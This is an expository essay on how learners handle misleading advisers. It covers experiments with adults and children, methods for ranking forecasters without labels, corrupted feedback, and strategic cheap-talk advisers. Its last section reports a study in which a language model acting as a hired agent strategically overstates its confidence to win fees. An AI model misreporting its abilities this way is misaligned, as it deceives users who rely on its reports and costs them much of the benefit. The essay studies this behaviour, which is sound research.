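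The rectangles players drew show how they used the clues. In Experiment 1, players in every group mostly drew small rectangles around the points, as if α were positive. With feedback, those with unhelpful providers drew larger ones, but the value of α that best fitted their choices was around zero. They had moved from trusting the provider to treating its clues as random, which is a form of discounting. The model predicted that they should go further and favor the largest rectangles that fitted the clues. Even players who had read the story didn't do this, so failing to detect the provider's intentions can't be the whole explanation. Many players with providers who weren't helpful said they didn't know how to interpret the clues and had just guessed.

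This task is harder than reversing a yes-or-no answer, because a rectangle has no single opposite. The player has to imagine what a deceiver would reveal, given what the deceiver thinks the player believes. The model also gave every rectangle the same probability before the first clue. If players expected medium-sized rectangles, they would have had a reason to avoid the largest ones, which would explain part of the gap between their choices and the model's predictions.

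Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2024), in *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, found that taking the provider's role did not improve players' performance, although they had thought it might. Players who had practised misleading others still struggled to learn a misleading provider's strategy. In a longer account of this research, *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) conclude that people assume helpful intent unless they get explicit feedback, and that even then they adjust less than the Bayesian model. Experience as a provider made it harder for players to stop assuming helpfulness when the clues were random.

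### Children and the empty box

Developmental psychologists have given young children a task that separates discounting from inverting more clearly. An adult hides a sticker in one of two places and then points to the empty one. A child who follows the signal is always wrong, one who ignores it is right half the time, and one who does the opposite is always right. The child has no earlier opinion and hears no argument, so choosing the indicated place much less than half the time is evidence that the child is inverting the signal.

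Couillard and Woodward (1999), in *Children's comprehension of deceptive points*, played this game with 30 children aged between three and four and a half. An adult confederate indicated the empty container by either pointing at it or placing a marker on it. Over ten rounds, three-year-olds were more likely to keep searching in the wrong place when the adult pointed than when the adult used a marker. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, found a similar difference between speech and arrows. All their three-year-olds searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw an adult mark that place with an arrow quickly learned to search in the other location, but those who heard the adult say the sticker was there kept searching there.

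These results might mean that young children distrust an arrow more easily than a spoken claim. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, suggested another explanation. A child who keeps finding an empty box under the marker might decide that the marker means "empty". That child would still trust the person who placed the marker and would only have changed their interpretation of it.

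To test this, Mascaro and Sperber used two puppets. The first was a "mean" puppet that always indicated the empty box, and the experimenter reminded the children each time that it didn't want them to find the prize. A "nice" puppet then took over, and the experimenter said that it did want them to find the prize. If the children had learned to distrust the mean puppet, they should have started following the signal again. The table shows how often three- and four-year-olds chose the indicated box:

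| Stage | Marker | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean puppet, before feedback | 62% | 75% |
| Mean puppet, last two rounds | 16% | 50% |
| Nice puppet afterwards | 20% | 66% |
| Nice puppet only (separate group) | 62.5% | 94% |

After seeing where the prize was in seven or eight rounds with the marker, the children chose the unmarked box 84% of the time. Hearing that the puppet was mean didn't lead them to avoid the marked box until they saw the outcomes. They still avoided it when the nice puppet placed the marker, which fits the idea that they had changed what they took the marker to mean.

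The arrow version had only four rounds with the mean puppet. In the last two, 11 of the 28 children avoided the indicated box both times and another 11 chose it both times, so the average of 50% does not mean that the children had learned to ignore the arrow. Among the 11 children who chose that box less often than at the start, the share of rounds in which they chose it fell from 95% to 23%, and it stayed low, at 18%, with the nice puppet.

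Mascaro and Sperber acknowledge that the children may simply have acquired a habit they couldn't change quickly, and that more rounds with the nice puppet might have changed it. Either way, avoiding the indicated box is not clear evidence of distrust. The children used a reversed signal successfully without applying what they knew about the puppet's intentions.

This explanation also fits three-year-olds' difficulty with pointing and speech. A child can give a marker on a box a new meaning because it has no fixed one. "It's in this one" already has a clear meaning, so to use the statement when it is false, the child has to keep that meaning and reject the claim. *Epistemology for Beginners* found that three-year-olds could already judge statements to be false, and suggests that young children who accept false claims may just be very trusting. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do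 not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children begin at about age five to mistrust informants whose interests conflict with theirs, such as opponents in a game.

The children's success doesn't show that they are better at inversion than the language models in Anand and colleagues' forecasting task. A child in the box game has to learn about only one signal, and every outcome shows that it is reversed, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had to find the misleading expert among four.

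## When does inverting an adviser fail?

In the box game, the children saw where the prize was after every round, the mean puppet marked the empty box every time, and it kept doing so after the children had worked out the pattern. If any of these conditions is missing, a learner who does the opposite of what an adviser recommends can do worse than one who ignores the advice.

### Without outcomes

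Suppose three forecasters work independently in a town where sun and rain are equally common. A is right on 65% of days, D on 5%, and a newcomer, F, on 80%. The learner hears their forecasts but never finds out what the weather was.

Now imagine a mirror-image town where the forecasters say exactly the same things, but every sunny day is rainy and every rainy day is sunny. All the accuracies are reversed:

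| | Town | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| A's accuracy | 65% | 35% |
| F's accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| D's accuracy | 5% | 95% |
| A and F agree | 59% | 59% |
| A and D agree | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| F and D agree | 23% | 23% |

The learner should invert D in the first town and trust D in the second. But the forecasts are identical in both, so no method can distinguish the towns using only the forecasts.

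The learner can work out almost everything else. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, start from the fact that agreement between independent sources depends on how accurate they are. If the two outcomes are equally common, the rule for two forecasters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ is:

share of days they agree − share they disagree = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

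This gives 0.18 for A and F, −0.27 for A and D, and −0.54 for F and D. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives the square of A's term, 0.09, so the term is either +0.3 or −0.3. A is therefore right on either 65% or 35% of days, and each choice determines the accuracies of F and D. Parisi and colleagues' method does the same for any number of sources, using all the pairs at once. It then uses the terms as voting weights, so it inverts D without seeing any outcomes, provided the sign is correct.

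This takes a lot of forecasts. After 100 days, the estimate of 0.18 for A and F still has a standard error of about 0.1. The patterns the method relies on would also be only about a fifth as strong if it rained on 95% of days.

The method also requires at least three informative sources. In the original town, B and C toss coins, so the only pattern is that A and D disagree on 63.5% of days. The learner can't tell which of the two is more informative, because swapping A's and D's forecasts would leave every pattern unchanged.

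### What breaks the tie

Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources are better than chance. A and F are better than chance in the first town, but only D is better than chance in the mirror image, so a learner making this assumption would correctly choose the first town and invert D.

An older method makes a similar assumption less openly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often different observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. In the weather example, their method would work like this:

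1. Guess the weather on each day, for example by taking a majority vote.
2. Estimate each forecaster's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
3. Use these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The true accuracies and their mirror image fit the forecasts equally well, so the first guess determines which the method is likely to reach. A majority vote of A, D and F is right on 54% of days, barely above the 50% needed to favor the true accuracies.

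If most sources are usually wrong, the assumption leads the learner to trust them and invert the reliable ones. Suppose a second forecaster as bad as D, with independent errors, replaces F. The learner would conclude that both bad forecasters are right 95% of the time and that A is usually wrong, so its own predictions would be right on about 4% of days. Conspiring sources are a separate problem, but Parisi and colleagues found that their method, unlike a simple majority vote, withstands a small enough group of them.

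A few known answers are a safer way to decide between the two towns. Once the learner has narrowed the possibilities to these two, seeing D get the weather wrong on one day favors the first town by 19 to 1. A second such day raises the odds to 361 to 1. The learner needs so little feedback because it has already inferred from the forecasts that D is either very good or very bad. Without any known answers, a listener can rely on its own knowledge, but this fails when the questions are too hard, as it did for the students who got no feedback.

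### The same ambiguity inside a language model

Researchers face this problem when they look for a model's knowledge of what is true in its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". They then trained a probe, a simple formula that converts the model's internal state into a probability that a statement is true. They gave the probe no correct answers. Its training loss only required the two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, to be consistent and confident:

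loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The loss is zero if the probe gives every true statement a probability of 1 and every false one 0, or if it does the reverse. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, which averaged 71.2% across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias toward one answer. A score chosen this way can't fall below 50%, so it shows that the probe separates true statements from false ones, but someone using the probe would still have to find out which group is true.

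They suggest that the word "and" could in principle show which group of statements is false. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always makes a false statement, so whichever group these combinations fall into must be the false one. This works because "and" treats truth and falsehood differently, whereas "not" only swaps them.

In one test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed high (82.1% before and 83.8% after). The probe could therefore recover information that the model's answers no longer reflected. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the feature such a probe finds may not be knowledge. In that case, neither reading would be reliable.

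### When the feedback is false

A learner may also receive false reports of some outcomes. If a random 20% of weather reports are false, D appears to be right on 23% of days instead of 5%. The learner still inverts D, but with a weight of −1.21 instead of −2.94. If more than half of the reports are false, D appears to be better than chance and the learner trusts it.

An opponent who chooses which outcomes to falsify can do more damage. In *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu study a learner that sees altered losses but is judged on its true losses. One of the K experts never makes a mistake, and the opponent can change each expert's record by at most C mistakes in total.

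If the learner knows C, it can keep every expert with at most C apparent mistakes and follow a randomly chosen one each round. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that its expected number of true mistakes is then at most:

(2C + 1) ln K + 2C

Suppose D is always wrong, so that the opposite of D is a perfect expert. If the list contains the four forecasters and their opposites, and ten weather reports are false, the learner makes at most about 64 mistakes, however many days it plays. A learner that dropped every expert after one apparent mistake would drop the opposite of D after the first false report.

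Multiplicative weights does worse than the elimination method because it relies heavily on small differences between records. The opponent can give the perfect expert C false errors, then hide the errors of one bad expert at a time. Each bad expert in turn seems slightly better than the others, so the algorithm follows it and makes mistakes that don't show up in the record. With a fixed learning rate, ten times as much corruption can cause roughly a hundred times as many mistakes, compared with about ten times as many for the elimination method.

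Usually the learner doesn't know C. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can do nearly as well as if it did, by starting with a low guess, then doubling the guess and restarting whenever the record shows that the guess was too low. If the learner instead gradually adjusts the learning rate of multiplicative weights without restarting, the number of mistakes grows almost as fast as C^1.5 in the worst case.

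### When the source changes

Even with accurate feedback, a learner that inverts D is betting that D will stay wrong. Suppose D is wrong on each of the first 20 days and then right every day, perhaps because D has finally learned to read the symbols on the weather map. The table shows the expected mistakes of three learners:

| Learner | Days 1–20 | Days 21–40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores D and follows A | 7 | 7 | 14 |
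| Uses D's full record | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Uses D's record, with old evidence fading | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The second learner inverts D's advice whenever D has been wrong more often than right. After the change, it takes 20 days for D's right answers to equal its wrong ones, and the learner is wrong on all of those days. Compared with following A, the learner makes 6.5 fewer mistakes before the change and 13 more after it.

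The third learner multiplies its old counts by 0.9 each day before adding the latest result. By the time D changes, the 20 errors count as only 8.8. Their total weight keeps shrinking, so the learner begins to trust D after six correct forecasts.

Forgetting makes the learner less accurate if the sources don't change. At this rate of fading, a record never holds more than the equivalent of ten days of evidence. That is plenty for recognizing D, but A's accuracy is much closer to chance, so the learner would mistake A for a reversed source on around one day in 12. It could use a longer memory for A than for D, or use Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm for experts whose quality changes.

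The learner can also estimate the probability, s, that D has changed and is now right 95% of the time instead of 5%. Inverting D then gives an accuracy of 95% − 90% × s. This is better than following A if s is below one third. Without A, inverting D is better than tossing a coin if s is below one half. It therefore makes sense to stop inverting sooner when the learner has a decent alternative.

The reverse change is just as harmful to a learner who trusts D. If D is right for 20 days and then starts to mislead, the learner with the full record will be wrong for the next 20 days.

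The transformer that learned to invert a misleading expert weighted old and new evidence equally. Yet when Anand and colleagues tested it on sequences where the best expert changed every 10, 25 or 50 rounds, or where the experts' accuracies drifted, it had lower regret than multiplicative weights. This doesn't show that the model adapts quickly, because standard multiplicative weights doesn't discount old evidence either, and regret compares both with a single expert over the whole sequence. A change of best expert is also an easier test than a misleading expert becoming honest, because a learner that has been inverting that expert's advice then has to reverse its response completely.

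### When the source is wrong only on some topics

An adviser's accuracy can also vary with the subject. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 95% of yes-or-no questions about physics and right on 95% of those about history. If 80% of the questions are about physics, the adviser's overall accuracy is 23%, so a learner that tracks only overall accuracy will invert every answer. It will be right on 77% of all questions, but on only 5% of the history questions. If the two subjects are equally common, the adviser's overall accuracy is 50%, and the learner will ignore an adviser who could be useful on every question.

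A learner that kept a separate record for each topic would be right 95% of the time on both. But it would need evidence about each topic, and it would have to choose the right topics. A record of the adviser's physics answers doesn't show whether the reversal extends to chemistry, because that depends on why the adviser gets physics wrong.

### When the adviser expects to be inverted

Now suppose that D knows what the weather will be, wants the learner to be wrong, and knows that the learner may invert the forecast:

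| | Learner trusts D | Learner inverts D |
|---|---|---|
| D tells the truth | Learner is right | Learner is wrong |
| D lies | Learner is wrong | Learner is right |

This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If D usually lies, the learner should invert its forecasts. But if the learner usually inverts them, D should tell the truth. The only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for each to choose at random with equal probabilities. D's forecast then provides 0 bits of information about the weather. The learner is right half the time whether it trusts or inverts D, but 65% of the time if it follows A, so its best response is to discount D.

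A learner that uses D's record to decide whether to invert can do much worse than this. Suppose it relies only on D, trusting D if the record is above 50%, inverting D if it is below, and tossing a coin if it is even. D lies on the first day, so the learner inverts D on the second, when D tells the truth. The record is then even again, and D can repeat this pattern forever. The learner is right half the time on odd days and never on even days, an average of 25%.

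Adding A doesn't fully protect a learner that uses log-odds weights. D can repeatedly lie until its negative weight is just large enough to outvote A, then tell the truth once. In the long run, D tells the truth on 35% of days, and the learner is wrong on all of those days. On the other days, the learner follows A and is right 65% of the time, so its overall accuracy is about 42%. Over 1,000 days, it makes about 580 mistakes, while randomized multiplicative weights, with the advisers' opposites on its list, is guaranteed to make no more than about 382 in expectation.

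D can exploit the learner this way only by anticipating its response, which a tool with swapped labels or an honestly mistaken forecaster doesn't do.

### Outcomes chosen against a trained model

Anand and colleagues tested a transformer against an opponent that controlled the outcomes instead of the advice. The opponent saw the probability that the model gave to each outcome and then chose which one would occur.

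Anand and colleagues had trained this model on data for which multiplicative weights is the best method. A different model, trained on other data, had learned to invert a misleading expert. After 500 rounds on ordinary sequences of the first kind, the more successful of two training runs had a regret of 1.51, close to the 1.39 of multiplicative weights. Regret here is the learner's total log loss minus the best expert's.

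When the opponent chose the outcomes, the transformer's regret reached 47 within 500 rounds. Multiplicative weights guarantees a regret of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, in this setting, but the transformer's training gave it no such guarantee. The bound holds because multiplicative weights starts by giving each of the four experts a quarter of the weight, so it assigns any sequence of outcomes at least a quarter of the probability that the best expert does.

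The test doesn't show how a transformer that inverts a misleading expert would respond if the expert changed its advice to exploit the inversion. Testing this would require the opponent to control the expert's forecasts while the weather remained random.

### Advisers whose interests partly overlap with the learner's

Most advisers are neither perfectly honest nor completely opposed to the listener. Economists study them with models of cheap talk, in which sending a message costs nothing and the sender can lie. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarizes the classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in which messages become less informative as the two sides' goals diverge, until only uninformative "babbling" remains. Matching pennies is the extreme case, since one side's gain is always the other's loss.

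Sobel showed in 1985 that a sender in repeated encounters may be more honest to build credibility. This can help the listener for a while, but it also lets a hostile adviser prepare a damaging lie. D could tell the truth on 20 days when little depends on the weather, then lie on the day of the harvest. D would be accurate on about 95% of the days, but a learner that looked only at D's record would trust D on the one day when D had most to gain from lying. Remembering less of the past wouldn't help, because D's recent advice was true too.

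Advisers may also distort their forecasts because they want a good reputation. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who give probabilities and want as much weight as possible in the learner's vote. Suppose the learner reduces an expert's weight in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for sun and 0 for rain. An expert who believes that the probability of sun is b and reports p expects a loss of:

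b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

If b is below one half, the expert minimizes the expected loss by reporting 0, however uncertain the expert is. An expert who thinks the chance of sun is 49% will therefore report 0%. If a second expert is certain of sun and reports 100%, the learner receives reports that average 50%, although the experts' true beliefs average 74.5%. Squaring the difference instead removes this incentive, because the expected loss is then lowest when p equals b.

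These experts exaggerate, but they never report the outcome they think less likely, so inverting their forecasts would be a mistake. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention a similar "wet bias" in real weather forecasts for the public, where a 5% chance of rain may be reported as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. A learner should correct this by lowering the stated probability. Roughgarden and Schrijvers would rather ignore the reports of an expert who is consistently incorrect.

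### An AI agent that wants to be hired

Arghal and colleagues apply these ideas to an AI agent that reports how confident it is before each task. The user either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself at a higher cost. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low. An honest agent reports this chance, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most fees overall. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, and she learns whether it can do a task only if she hires it.

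They prove that, in a two-round version of this game, strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a "high confidence" report was followed by failure. A strategic agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation.

The user should invert a report, treating "low confidence" as the better sign, only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones and distort their reports enough to reverse the usual meaning. If the user thinks that 30% of agents are honest, strategic agents would have to report high confidence at least 43 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even then, the reversal can't be complete, so the inverted signal is always noisy. If strategic agents reported high confidence on every hard task, a failure after a "low confidence" report would be evidence that the agent was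 honest, and the user would no longer have a reason to prefer low reports.

When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, it overstated its confidence but didn't reverse its reports. It reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones. On average, a "high confidence" report therefore multiplies the odds that a task is easy by only about 1.8, while a "low confidence" report divides them by about 26. The user should give little weight to "high confidence" reports and trust "low confidence" ones almost completely.

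The model also exaggerated on real math questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 28.5 percentage points higher when its answer was right than when it was wrong. In the game, the difference fell to 13.9 points. Its confidence was still higher on average when it was right, so inverting its reports would have made the user's decisions worse.

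Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who believed every report from the exaggerating agent in the two-round game would lose 68% of the benefit that an honest agent would have provided. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could avoid 29% of that loss. The other 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so the user can't recover it by discounting or inverting them.
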